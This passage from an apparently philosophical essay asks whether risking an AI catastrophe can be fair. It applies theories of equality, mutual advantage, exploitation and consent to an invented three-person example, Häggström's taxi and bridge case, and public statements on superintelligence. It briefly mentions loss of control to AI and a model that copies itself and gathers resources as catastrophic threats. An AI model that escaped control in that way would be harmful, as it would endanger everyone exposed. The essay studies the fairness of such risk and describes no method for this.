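Philosophers have had a similar argument about how to divide the limited amount of greenhouse gas that the world can safely emit. Many campaigners and philosophers favour an equal amount per person. In *Just Emissions*, Simon Caney (2012) objects that this applies equality to the wrong thing, because egalitarians want people to have equal packages of goods overall, and someone with fewer emission permits may have more of something else. He calls judging one good by its own principle the method of isolation, and judging it together with other goods the method of integration.

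The view that equal exposure makes a risk fair is an example of isolation. If Caney's objection works for emissions, it seems to work for risk too, because a person's chance of death is only one of many things that affect how well her life goes.

The analogy is imperfect because emissions matter only for what people use them to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* compares two people with the same standard of living, one of whom uses fossil fuels and the other solar power. The solar user emits less but has no grounds for complaint. People are not indifferent in this way to their own chance of being killed, so someone could accept the argument about emissions and still think safety needs its own principle.

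Caney allows some exceptions, such as the right to vote, which money can't replace because it expresses the equal status of citizens. Defenders of equal exposure could make the same argument about safety, but imposing a new danger on the smallholder doesn't show her respect merely because it also threatens the shareholder. If respecting her status requires anything here, it requires a good enough reason for endangering her, and that reason is hard to judge without asking who benefits.

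Caney's *Distributive Justice and Climate Change*, a later handbook chapter, makes a related point. Some people think it unfair to charge past polluters for harm they could not have foreseen. Caney replies that this complaint ignores what the polluters gained from the same emissions. Once we include those gains, it may not be unfair to make them pay some of the cost. In the AI example, the same reasoning favours the smallholder, because her burden looks like everyone else's on its own but looks worse once we include the gains.

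The chapter also distinguishes two degrees of integration. In the moderate version, a good keeps its own principle, but other considerations can modify that principle, as when a court fines drivers according to their speed but makes an exception for a medical emergency. In the strong version, which Caney prefers, the good has no principle of its own and counts only as part of a total package.

Some reject the strong version of this view. In a thesis on climate change, Alex McLaughlin denies that a general theory of justice alone should determine how to share the burdens. He relies mainly on two principles based on people's capacity, one of which justifies the emissions people need for subsistence. Others defend isolation on practical grounds, arguing that people disagree so deeply about global justice that negotiators who tried to resolve every issue together might fail to reach any agreement.

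Caney doubts that treating issues in isolation makes agreement easier, and cites the treaties that protect the ozone layer. He draws on Richard Benedick's history of the negotiations, according to which countries could agree to limit the damaging chemicals only because they combined the limits with financial help for developing countries, access to substitute technologies and a threat of trade restrictions. Poorer countries accepted a burden as part of a package. This is only one case, and Caney acknowledges that linking issues doesn't always help.

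### How wide the package should be

Anyone who judges the fairness of a package has to decide what it includes. The narrowest package includes only the effects of AI. A wider one includes all the technological risks that people exchange over time, as in Hansson's example of the two factories. The widest includes everything a person has.

With the narrowest package, the smallholder expects to lose 0.55 units, so the arrangement fails. But judging every activity this narrowly would forbid most of them. For example, a person who lives beside a factory and never uses its product loses from that factory, considered alone, even if she gains a great deal from industry as a whole.

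For the intermediate package, suppose that the smallholder gains 4 units from vaccines, fertiliser and weather forecasts, after subtracting the risks of all technologies other than AI. Adding AI reduces her net gain to 3.45, so she still benefits from technology as a whole. If the rest of the package is equitable, AI might now be acceptable.

She can reasonably reply that she would keep her vaccines if nobody built advanced AI, so they give her no reason to accept it. If past benefits could justify unrelated new risks, developers could impose seven projects like this one on her, each taking 0.55 units from her, without using up her 4 units. Technology would still benefit her overall after the seventh, but she would have lost nearly all of that benefit to projects that did nothing for her.

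A better rule would combine activities only when they depend on each other. Drivers can't have the freedom to use the roads without giving it to others, so the benefits and dangers of driving belong together. Defenders of AI could argue that vaccines and AI also depend on each other, since both come from a society that lets people experiment without first proving that everyone will gain. That is a reasonable argument against a general ban on risky research, but it is much weaker against a rule covering only inventions that could kill everyone, because a society could adopt that rule and still produce vaccines.

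An exchange over time also has a problem specific to catastrophes. Hansson notes that good and bad luck tend to even out over many decisions, as with rules for car safety, but that nothing could even out a nuclear war. Developers might promise the smallholder a larger share of some later technology. An extra benefit of about 0.58 units if AI succeeds would cancel her expected loss, because 0.95 × 0.58 is about 0.55. But she gets nothing if the catastrophe happens, and otherwise she has to rely on the developers to keep their promise.

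With the widest package, we compare people's whole lives, so whether the combination is fair depends on a general theory of justice. Someone who wants equality will object to AI in the example, because it widens the gap in expected well-being between the shareholder and the smallholder. Someone who wants only to guarantee everyone a minimum of 25 units of expected well-being will accept it, since the smallholder expects 29.45. If the minimum is 40, she was already below it before anyone built AI, and the project leaves her below it.

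| What the package includes | The smallholder's position | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The effects of AI only | Expected loss of 0.55 | Fails the demand for advantage |
| AI and all other technologies | Expected gain of 3.45 | Meets the demand for advantage; equity depends on how others fare |
| Everything she has | Expected well-being of 29.45, against 62.7 for the employee and 114 for the shareholder | Fails if the aim is equality; passes if the aim is a minimum of 25 |

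A wide package can also make very unequal gains look fair. Suppose AI would raise the smallholder's well-being from 30 to 70 and do nothing for the employee or the shareholder. With a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the smallholder's expected well-being would be 66.5, the employee's 57 and the shareholder's 76. If we counted only the effects of AI, the employee and the shareholder could complain that they ran the same risk as the smallholder for no benefit, with expected losses of 3 and 4 units. If we counted everything, the gap between the shareholder and the smallholder would fall from 50 units to 9.5. An egalitarian might welcome this, but Hansson would still have to ask whether the wider system worked to the advantage of the two who lost.

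### Whether wealth can buy the right to endanger people

The worry that a rich company could pay poor people to accept danger is most serious for a wide package, because even unrelated gifts might count as payment. Suppose a mill owner has built a school and a clinic for his village and now wants to install a cheap boiler that might explode. If all his gifts count, the villagers may still be better off with him than without him, despite the danger. A poorer owner who couldn't afford such gifts could not defend the same boiler this way. An AI company could likewise give away a small part of its fortune and claim that the world was still better off overall, despite the risk it imposed.

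Part of the answer is that the owner could keep the school and repair the boiler, so the rule about connected activities excludes his past generosity from the calculation. But the rule doesn't exclude a payment made specifically in return for the danger, and the villagers might accept such a payment because they are poor.

Caney thinks more of one good can make up for a shortage of another, but only to a point, because someone with too little food, health or sleep can't enjoy the other things she has. Safety seems an even clearer case, since money is no use to someone who is dead. A supporter of packages can therefore set a cap on risk that no payment can raise, and judge risks below the cap together with their benefits.

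Payments may also fail to reach the people in danger. Caney discusses unreliable trustees, such as a government that receives resources on behalf of its citizens and keeps them. If AI companies paid a poor country's government to tolerate the risk, the exchange might look fair in the national accounts while the smallholder, whose package includes only what she actually gets, received nothing.

It is much harder to say where the maximum should be. Hansson reports that proposals for the level below which a lethal risk is of little concern are most commonly 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and rarely above 1 in 10,000. Those are thresholds for ignoring a risk, so the maximum for risks that bring large benefits could reasonably be higher. But the 5 percent risk in the invented example is 500 times as high as 1 in 10,000, and a developer would need a much better justification for it than a generous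 payment.

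## The view that unequal gains are fair if everyone gains

People who hold the third position keep Hansson's demand for advantage but drop his demand for a fair share. They ask only for *mutual advantage*, meaning that every exposed person has a positive net prospect. In the version of the invented example where success raises the smallholder's well-being to 32, she expects to gain 0.4 units and the shareholder expects to gain 34, which is 85 times as much. On this view, that arrangement is fair because she is better off with it than without it, but the original version, in which she expects to lose 0.55 units, is unfair.

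### Three meanings of "everyone gains"

The claim that AI will be good for everyone may mean that its total benefits exceed its total costs, that each person can expect to gain, or that the poorest people will do as well as possible. Economists and philosophers test each of these claims differently, and the invented example gets a different result on each test.

The test for total benefits goes back to 1939, when the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks wanted a way to call a policy an improvement even though some people lost from it. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, which were tariffs on imported grain. The repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. Kaldor argued that a policy passes if the winners could repay the losers in full and still come out ahead. In Hicks's version, the policy passes if the losers could not profitably bribe the winners to give it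 up. Economists call this the *compensation test*, and much of cost-benefit analysis is based on it.

The invented example passes both versions easily, if we suppose people can transfer well-being unit for unit. The shareholder could cancel the smallholder's loss by giving her about 0.58 units if AI succeeds, and he would hardly notice. She would give at most 0.55 units to stop the project, while he would want 34 to give it up.

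But the test requires only that the winners *could* pay. Kaldor thought whether they should pay was a political question, and a smallholder still loses 0.55 units if the shareholder could compensate her but doesn't. A project also passes the test more easily when its losers are poor. Economists usually apply the test in money, and a poor person may accept a small sum for a serious loss because she needs the money.

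Mutual advantage comes from a stricter idea, the Pareto improvement, named after Vilfredo Pareto. It is a change that benefits somebody and leaves nobody worse off. The *ex ante Pareto principle* applies this idea to people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and Harsanyi relied on it when he argued for adding up expected well-being. The principle in its usual form applies only when nobody expects to lose. The third position turns it into a requirement, so a single expected loss makes an arrangement unfair. On this view, the smallholder's expected loss of 0.55 units makes AI unfair however much the shareholder gains.

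AI development is mutually advantageous only if each person still stands to gain after we include the 5 percent chance that everyone dies. A developer who promises that AI will benefit everyone may be thinking only of success, which would leave all three people better off than before.

The third test is the *difference principle* of John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities of income and wealth are just only if they bring the greatest possible benefit to the people who have least. Rawls meant it for the main institutions of a single society and declined to extend it to the world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, cite Charles Beitz and Simon Caney, who extended his approach by arguing that the same principles of justice should apply to the world economy as within a state. Applying the difference principle to a single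 technology goes further than that, but it is useful here because it requires comparing AI with all the available alternatives.

Suppose developers could also proceed more slowly. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 1 percent, but the gains would arrive later, so success would bring the three people only 110, 65 and 30.8 units over their lifetimes.

| Expected well-being | Shareholder | Employee | Smallholder |
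|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| AI as in the example | 114 | 62.7 | 29.45 |
| Slower AI | 108.9 | 64.35 | 30.49 |

If the only choice is between the first two rows, the difference principle favours having no advanced AI, because the smallholder does better without it. If slower AI is also possible, the principle favours that. If the shareholder could give the smallholder 10 of his units after a success, she would get 0.95 × 41 = 38.95 with the AI in the example, which is more than she gets in any row of the table.

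The difference principle can allow arrangements that mutual advantage rules out, so it isn't simply a stricter version of the latter. In the previous section's example, AI raised the smallholder to 70 units and did nothing for the other two. The lowest expected well-being in the group would rise from 30 to 57, so a follower of Rawls could approve. Someone who insisted on mutual advantage could not, because the employee and the shareholder would both expect to lose.

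### Altman's "bad things"

Public arguments about AI often weigh total benefits against total harms. In October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was asked on Politico's podcast *Decoded* how his view of AI rules differed from that of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Altman replied that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and for the sake of people's agency, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*. He would not give up those benefits for a guarantee against major hacks, scams and misuse, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI.

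This is close to the compensation test, since it weighs all the good against all the bad. The result is the same whether or not a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam is among the people who gain. Altman does care about who can use the technology. Some people want a single laboratory to hold the most dangerous AI and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. But wide access only gives people a chance to gain, and mutual advantage requires that everyone actually gains.

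*Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a reply from Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, who paraphrased Altman's message as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". The paraphrase is uncharitable, because Altman was talking about the good that users would do. Still, there can be a large net gain even when most of it goes to the people asking everyone else to put up with the harm.

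Altman told Politico that people should accept "bounded risks" but not "the really catastrophic risk", in which he included a serious loss of control to AI. He was therefore not defending a gamble like the one in the invented example. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reports that he had told Fortune in September that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. Sunil adds that Altman called a 10 percent risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade unacceptable and insisted that OpenAI would not take it. So he weighs total benefits against total harms for scams and hacks, but sets a limit for catastrophes. He would still have to put a number on that limit, because no developer can reduce the chance of losing control to zero.

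### Why large gains might be acceptable

Mutual advantage is a stronger standard than the compensation test because it rules out an uncompensated loss for the smallholder. Its defenders still need to justify allowing very unequal gains.

One defence of unequal gains is that they pay for the work. In a 1661 tract, the philosopher John Locke imagined a merchant sending one shipload of corn to Dunkirk, which was close to famine, and another to Ostend, where conditions were normal. He thought the merchant could fairly charge much more at Dunkirk, provided that the buyers could afford it. He argued that merchants need high prices in good markets to cover their losses in bad ones, and that banning those prices would "quickly put an end to merchandising" (quoted in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, 2001). Similarly, for each successful investor there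 may be several who backed a company that failed, so the shareholder's 34 units may be less excessive than they look beside the employee's 2.7. If nobody would invest for less, the employee's gain depends on the shareholder's.

This argument justifies only as much inequality as it takes to attract investment. If the shareholder would have invested for an expected gain of 15 units, the other 19 were not needed to bring AI about, and a defender must give another reason for letting him keep them.

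Profits can also pay for things that later reach everyone. Volvo could employ the engineer Nils Bohlin because it sold cars, and when he invented the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, the company let other manufacturers use the design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. The usual compromise is a patent, which gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. How far the gains from AI will spread this way is an empirical question. A defender of mutual advantage doesn't need to settle it in advance, because the position requires only that each person's net prospect be positive.

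The most persuasive defence is that denying everyone a gain because some would gain more helps nobody. Suppose a government bans AI in the version where the smallholder expects to gain 0.4 units. The shareholder loses 34 units and the employee 2.7, but the smallholder also loses 0.4. This is the levelling-down objection again, applied to a benefit instead of a danger. The smallholder could lose much more than 0.4 units from a ban, given the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates of how much the worst-off could gain.

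If the government has only these two options, the argument is very hard to answer. Someone who still wants the ban has to tell the smallholder to give up something she wants so that the shareholder can't have something he wants. Most critics of unequal gains deny that these are the only options and object to the terms of the deal.

### Good for both sides and still unfair

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer studied deals that benefit both parties and still seem wrong, which he calls *mutually advantageous exploitation*. In the 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*, he describes a hardware store that raises the price of a snow shovel from 15 to 30 dollars during an unexpected blizzard. A customer who needs the shovel badly enough is better off paying 30 dollars than going without, but many people would say that the owner has exploited her. Her complaint is that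 she paid too much, even though she gained from the sale.

Suppose the shovel is worth 40 dollars to the customer and the owner would sell it for as little as 10. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the total gain they divide is always 30 dollars.

| Price | Customer's gain | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $25 | $5 |
| $30 | $10 | $20 |
| $39 | $1 | $29 |

Within this range, every extra dollar for the owner comes from the customer. If mutual advantage were enough for fairness, all three prices would be equally fair. But the customer's need doesn't make every deal unfair. Wertheimer points out that a surgeon who charges a reasonable fee for a life-saving operation does not exploit the patient, even though the patient has no real choice but to pay.

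A defender of the owner can reply that the owner could have stayed home during the blizzard and few people would have blamed him. The customer would then have had no shovel. It seems strange that selling her one for 30 dollars, which she prefers to having none, could be worse than keeping the store closed.

The puzzle supports the shovel seller more than it supports AI developers. A customer who dislikes the price of a shovel can leave the store no worse off than if it had never opened, but the smallholder bears the risk of an AI catastrophe whether or not she accepts what the developers offer in return.

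If some divisions of a joint gain are unfair, we need a way to identify the fair ones. Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer proposed comparing the terms with those the parties would have reached in a hypothetical competitive market. Locke had held a similar view. He thought a merchant could charge the going rate, even when a shortage had pushed it up, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sold for 100.

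Nobody sells permission to endanger the world, so we have to imagine what a competitive price for it would be. Competition between shops keeps prices down because customers can buy elsewhere. A developer whose system could kill everyone would need everyone's permission and couldn't turn to another seller if one refused, so each seller could hold out for a large part of the gain. Rival developers would also bid against one another until the winner earned little more than a normal return on the investment. On that reasoning, the shareholder should keep far less than 34 units, but we can't work out from this imagined market how billions of sellers would divide the rest.

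Wertheimer's proposal also leaves out how well off the parties were before they met. Someone who judges only the terms of the deal ignores that the shareholder started with 80 units and the smallholder with 30. The philosopher Ruth Sample has criticised the proposal as conservative.

It is less clear that the shareholder exploits the smallholder at all. Wertheimer held that an exploiter must gain something from the victim, as the store owner gains from his customer. The shareholder would make just as much money if the smallholder didn't exist, so perhaps he merely endangers her. *Structural exploitation*, a category in the Stanford Encyclopedia's current entry on exploitation, fits her case better. It occurs when the rules of an institution unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. If the rules let a company impose a worldwide risk without compensating the people it endangers, the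 company gains at their expense by keeping the money it would otherwise owe them.

### Gains compared with what

So far we have measured the smallholder's gain or loss by comparing her prospects with AI to her prospects without it. Wertheimer notes that we can also compare a person's outcome with what she would get from a fair deal. The customer who pays 30 dollars for a shovel gains compared with having no shovel, but loses 15 dollars compared with a fair deal if the fair price is 15. He thought the choice of comparison only changes the labels, because we would still need to separate people who lose on both comparisons from people who lose on one.

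The choice of baseline matters much more to someone who judges fairness by mutual advantage, because it determines who counts as a loser. The next table compares AI in the invented example with three baselines. In the last baseline, the three people divide the total expected gain of 36.15 units equally, so each receives 12.05.

| Gain or loss from AI as in the example | Compared with no AI | Compared with slower AI | Compared with an equal share of AI's gains |
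|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | +34 | +5.1 | +21.95 |
| Employee | +2.7 | −1.65 | −9.35 |
| Smallholder | −0.55 | −1.04 | −12.6 |

Only the smallholder has a complaint if the baseline is a world without advanced AI. If the baseline is slower AI, the employee has one too, because the added danger of moving faster outweighs the earlier benefits for her. Only the shareholder gains from the speed, but his 5.1 units would be enough to compensate the other two, so the project still passes the compensation test.

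Developers can't easily dismiss slower AI development as unrealistic, since Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026 and Altman backed him the same day. But an alternative can be possible without being the right baseline. Somebody would prefer a different version of almost any arrangement, so if every possible alternative counted, almost nothing would be to everyone's advantage. Critics need to show that people are entitled to the slower version. Their best argument is probably an analogy with driving. A driver who could make a street much safer by arriving a few minutes later owes the residents that delay, even if the residents benefit from having a road.

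The project has to be compared with what would happen if every company building such a system held back. A developer might prefer a fourth baseline, a world in which a rival builds the same system anyway. By that measure the project adds little danger, and the smallholder loses almost nothing from it. But if every company used that baseline, ten of them could each claim to have made no difference even though together they created the entire risk.

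A story that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh tell illustrates the case for a fair-share baseline. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business. A Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published a similar design in 1723, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice. The Chamberlens and their patients were better off than if nobody had invented forceps, and no one was worse off. But for about a century, people died who would have lived if the family had shared the design.

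Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their arguments is that inventors draw on knowledge that people all over the world have built up and still maintain. AI companies do this on an industrial scale, using public research, publicly funded education and data from the internet. A farmer or a remote islander may have contributed nothing, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can separate each person's contribution, so the best practical way to honour these claims is to spread the benefits to everyone. They also want inventors to earn a return, and they accept that people may disagree about how much everyone else is owed and whether the shares should be equal. Their argument therefore supports giving the smallholder something, but it doesn't establish that she should get 12.05 units.

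A fair-share baseline also changes the third position greatly. If the total gain is fixed and each person must receive at least a fair share of it, nobody can receive more than that, which rules out the large inequalities the position is supposed to allow. They become possible only if a bigger reward for the shareholder increases the total enough to give everyone more than an equal share of the smaller gain. That is close to Rawls's own argument for inequality. Anyone who wants to defend unequal gains without a theory of fair shares has to compare AI with no AI or with slower AI, and the smallholder in the invented example loses on both comparisons.

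## The view that the exposed must also have a say

Suppose developers improved the smallholder's package until she could expect a large gain. People who hold the fourth position would still object if nobody had asked for her consent. Most people think a surgeon who operates without a patient's permission wrongs him, even if the operation was likely to help, because the risk was the patient's to accept or refuse. On this view, developers likewise need the agreement of everyone whose life they put at risk, even if the gamble is a good one for each of them.

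### The taxi driver and the bridge

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applies this idea to AI in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He first asks readers to imagine that they are in the back seat of a taxi with their two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to jump it, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

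Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. He thinks three differences give Altman more reason for restraint. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. The stakes are also far higher, since a new model could do much more good than saving five minutes but might endanger 8 billion people instead of four. Finally, Altman has asked almost nobody, whereas the driver asks his passengers.

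The driver would die in the crash too, and everyone in the car would save the same five minutes. The risks and benefits are therefore about as equal as they could be, yet he has no right to jump the bridge while his passengers protest. The example doesn't quite isolate consent, though, because risking death to save five minutes is so unreasonable that we might object to the jump for that reason alone.

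Suppose instead that you are alone in the taxi with chest pains, and reaching the hospital five minutes sooner would raise your chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The jump is now probably worth the risk, but the driver should still ask you if he can. If you were unconscious, he could reasonably act on a guess about what you would want. AI developers can't use that excuse, because they have had years to ask.

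Häggström cites as a precedent the Trinity test of July 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear weapon. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström dates the report to 1946, after the test, so its last sentence is weak evidence of what the physicists believed beforehand, though it does suggest that they had not fully settled the matter by then.

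He sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The company judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Neither GPT-4 nor the Trinity test caused a catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the people responsible were entitled to take the risk, because they could only decide on what they knew at the time. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime weapons programme, which gave it a reason for not asking the public that a company advertising its products doesn't have.

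### Who decides, who gains and who is exposed

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, offers a way to sort these cases. The analyst first identifies who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides whether to take it. One person can have more than one of these roles, and the analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations.

| | Who decides | Who benefits | Who is exposed |
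|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping the bridge, if the driver asks | Driver and passengers | Driver and passengers | Driver and passengers |
| Trinity test | US government and its scientists | Mainly the United States and its allies | Everyone |
| AI in the invented example | Developers and their investors | Shareholder greatly, employee slightly | Everyone |

A passenger whom the driver consults has all three roles, while the smallholder is only exposed to the risk. Developers and investors also have all three roles, but they decide for billions of people whose stakes differ from theirs. An honest shareholder who considers only his own prospects could still choose a level of danger, such as 20 percent, that is bad for the smallholder.

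The last step of *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* combines assessments of each person's risks and benefits, of how these are distributed, and of rights and power. The smallholder could do well on the first two assessments and still have no power over the decision.

Some campaigners want questions like these built into ordinary government. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *The Fight Over AI Is Really a Fight Over Who Governs* (2026) recommends that public bodies buying AI systems ask who benefits, who is exposed and who can challenge the outcome. Its proposals include a public hearing before a school district buys a grading algorithm and public review of decisions about the most advanced models. Parents can at least complain to a school board, while the smallholder has nowhere to take a complaint about a laboratory on another continent.

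### A veto or a vote

If everyone had a right to refuse a risk of human extinction, any one person could stop an entire AI project, because nobody can refuse that risk only for themselves. If even one person in a million objected, 8,000 people would veto the project. Informed consent in medicine, the obvious model for giving people a say, works because each patient can refuse treatment without stopping anyone else's operation.

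Häggström accepts that such a veto is unworkable because it would cause the stalemate Hansson described. But in Hansson's view, anything less would not be informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit large engineering projects.

He still requires democratically legitimate consent from the population as a whole. He argues that even a successful AI project would probably severely disrupt the labour market and transform every part of society, so people should have a say in the good outcome as well as the bad one. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He thought neither condition was met when he wrote.

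But if people must consent to the risks of AI, they might also have to consent to those of cars and coal fires. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, suggests a way to draw the line. Like Hansson, he recognises a qualified right not to be exposed to risk, but he adds a right, within limits, to do things that put others at some risk. A general ban on some activities would restrict people's freedom too much, while general permission for others would do too much damage to the well-being of those affected. Driving seems to belong in the first group, since a ban would restrict almost everybody. A ban on superintelligence would directly restrict a few companies, while permission could kill everyone, so requiring consent is easier to justify in this case.

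In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) says that even he finds a worldwide veto "a bit much", but he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. This requires much more than winning an election in one country. Even if American voters elected a government that favours superintelligence, developers would still lack permission from most of the people they endanger.

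Häggström criticizes Nick Bostrom's paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, which weighs the risk of catastrophe against the years of life people could gain. He complains that it contains "not a word about consent" and sees "a shockingly elitist mindset" in the omission. This is a little harsh, since someone can study which gamble is best for people without claiming the right to take it for them. A medical researcher, for example, doesn't need patients' permission to publish a finding that an operation extends life.

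Still, Bostrom's own comparison supports Häggström. Bostrom likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and surgeons need consent for such surgery. Häggström also suspects that people would refuse. He thinks the average person, if asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in return for a life of 1,000 years, would find the question absurd. He is guessing about public opinion, but if he is right, asking people would change the decision.

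In the invented example, the shareholder and the employee expect to gain, so a majority vote would approve AI by two to one and the smallholder would bear a risk she voted against. The real world has far more smallholders than major shareholders, but any majority can accept a bad deal on behalf of a minority. Someone who takes the smallholder's side therefore has to insist on a good package as well as majority consent.

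### An imagined right to refuse

Contractualists give every person something like a veto, though nobody actually votes. The best-known contractualist theory is in the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that, on this theory, an action is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only reasons that belong to a single person count, so small benefits to many people don't add up. On this view, killing one person to spare ten million people slight discomfort is wrong, because none of them has a complaint as serious as that of the person killed.

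The word "reasonably" keeps this from being a real veto. A person can't reasonably reject a principle for the burden it puts on her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

Contractualists disagree about how to count burdens that are only possible. In Endörfer's example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, lives under a flight path. He has a one-in-a-million chance over his lifetime of severe injury from falling debris, and ten million people are in the same position. Ex ante contractualists would allow the flights, because each of these people has only a tiny complaint. Ex post contractualists would prohibit them, because somebody will almost certainly be badly hurt, and that person's full injury outweighs any one passenger's loss of a flight.

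*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James, 2012) recommends the ex ante version, partly because the ex post version makes most public policy hard to justify. *Contractualism and social risk* (Johann Frick, 2015) also defends the ex ante version and discusses mass vaccination, where the children who risk side effects are the ones the vaccine protects. Frick calls a case "competitive at the ex ante stage" when people's interests conflict from the start, as Jeb's and the passengers' do.

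If everyone had a good chance of sharing the gains, AI would resemble a vaccination programme. The more concentrated the gains are, the more AI resembles Jeb's case, because more people run the risk for somebody else's benefit. But Endörfer points out that the ex ante test can permit a risk even in a case like Jeb's, provided the risk is remote. The smallholder's 5 percent risk is 50,000 times Jeb's, so her complaint is not negligible.

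Oddly, the ex post test is stricter about aircraft than about extinction. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. Falling debris meets that condition because it strikes people independently, and about ten of the ten million are expected to be injured. A 5 percent risk of extinction doesn't meet it, because there is a 95 percent chance that nobody is killed. Endörfer allows that in such cases even ex post contractualists might discount the harm by its probability. They would then be weighing much the same thing as ex ante contractualists.

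The smallholder can reasonably reject a principle that permits AI without compensation, because a principle that permitted it only if the winners compensated the losers would still leave the shareholder with a gain of more than 33 units. If a ban were the only alternative, the comparison would seem to favour the shareholder, since he would forgo 34 expected units under a ban, while she would lose only 0.55 under permission.

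Under Scanlon's test, people's reasons for wanting particular things, such as bodily integrity, also count alongside their well-being, and a risk of death is a different kind of burden from a smaller fortune. But a patient whom AI could cure would have the same kind of complaint against a ban, so this point doesn't settle the matter in the smallholder's favour.

Rahul Kumar, another contractualist whom Endörfer discusses, would permit air travel provided that airlines take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. An AI developer could take due care but could not compensate the victims of extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

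None of this gives the smallholder an actual say. Contractualists consult typical standpoints instead of real people, so a developer could run through the whole test without asking anyone. Kumar allows objections to a type of conduct apart from its consequences. The smallholder might use this to reject any principle that lets a company gamble with her life without asking her, even on good terms. Another, practical reason to ask real people is that they differ in how much risk they will accept. An outsider who knew only that the employee's expected gain was 2.7 units could not tell whether she was too cautious to want the gamble.

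### Public buy-in

The demand for a say has also become political. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Almost 65,000 people signed within about ten days, according to the institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

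Developers would have to meet both conditions. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the signatories would still want the public to accept it first. But the statement leaves open how much support counts as strong and which public has to give it.

Who gets a say matters because people in different countries have very different stakes. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether this was acceptable, and added, "We did." But the poll covered only the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people, so it did not ask humanity as a whole.

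In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, a November 2026 essay in *TIME*, the researcher Aditya Vashistha argues that most countries have little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises his evidence. The United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, and China received 10 percent. All other countries shared the remaining 18 percent, although nearly four in five people live in them. Three-quarters of the more than 10,000 researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2025 worked for employers in the United States or China.

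Computing capacity is only a rough measure of influence, but a government with no large data centres can't slow AI development by restricting them. It can keep foreign AI systems out of its schools and hospitals, which protects its citizens from a bad grading algorithm but not from a catastrophe that starts abroad. Refusing these systems may even leave citizens worse off, since they would lose the benefits while still facing the risk.

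Living in a leading country doesn't guarantee a say either. An American can vote for a candidate who promises to restrict AI, but has to weigh that promise against the candidate's views on everything else. This is presumably why Häggström wants elections in which AI is a central issue.

### The cost of waiting

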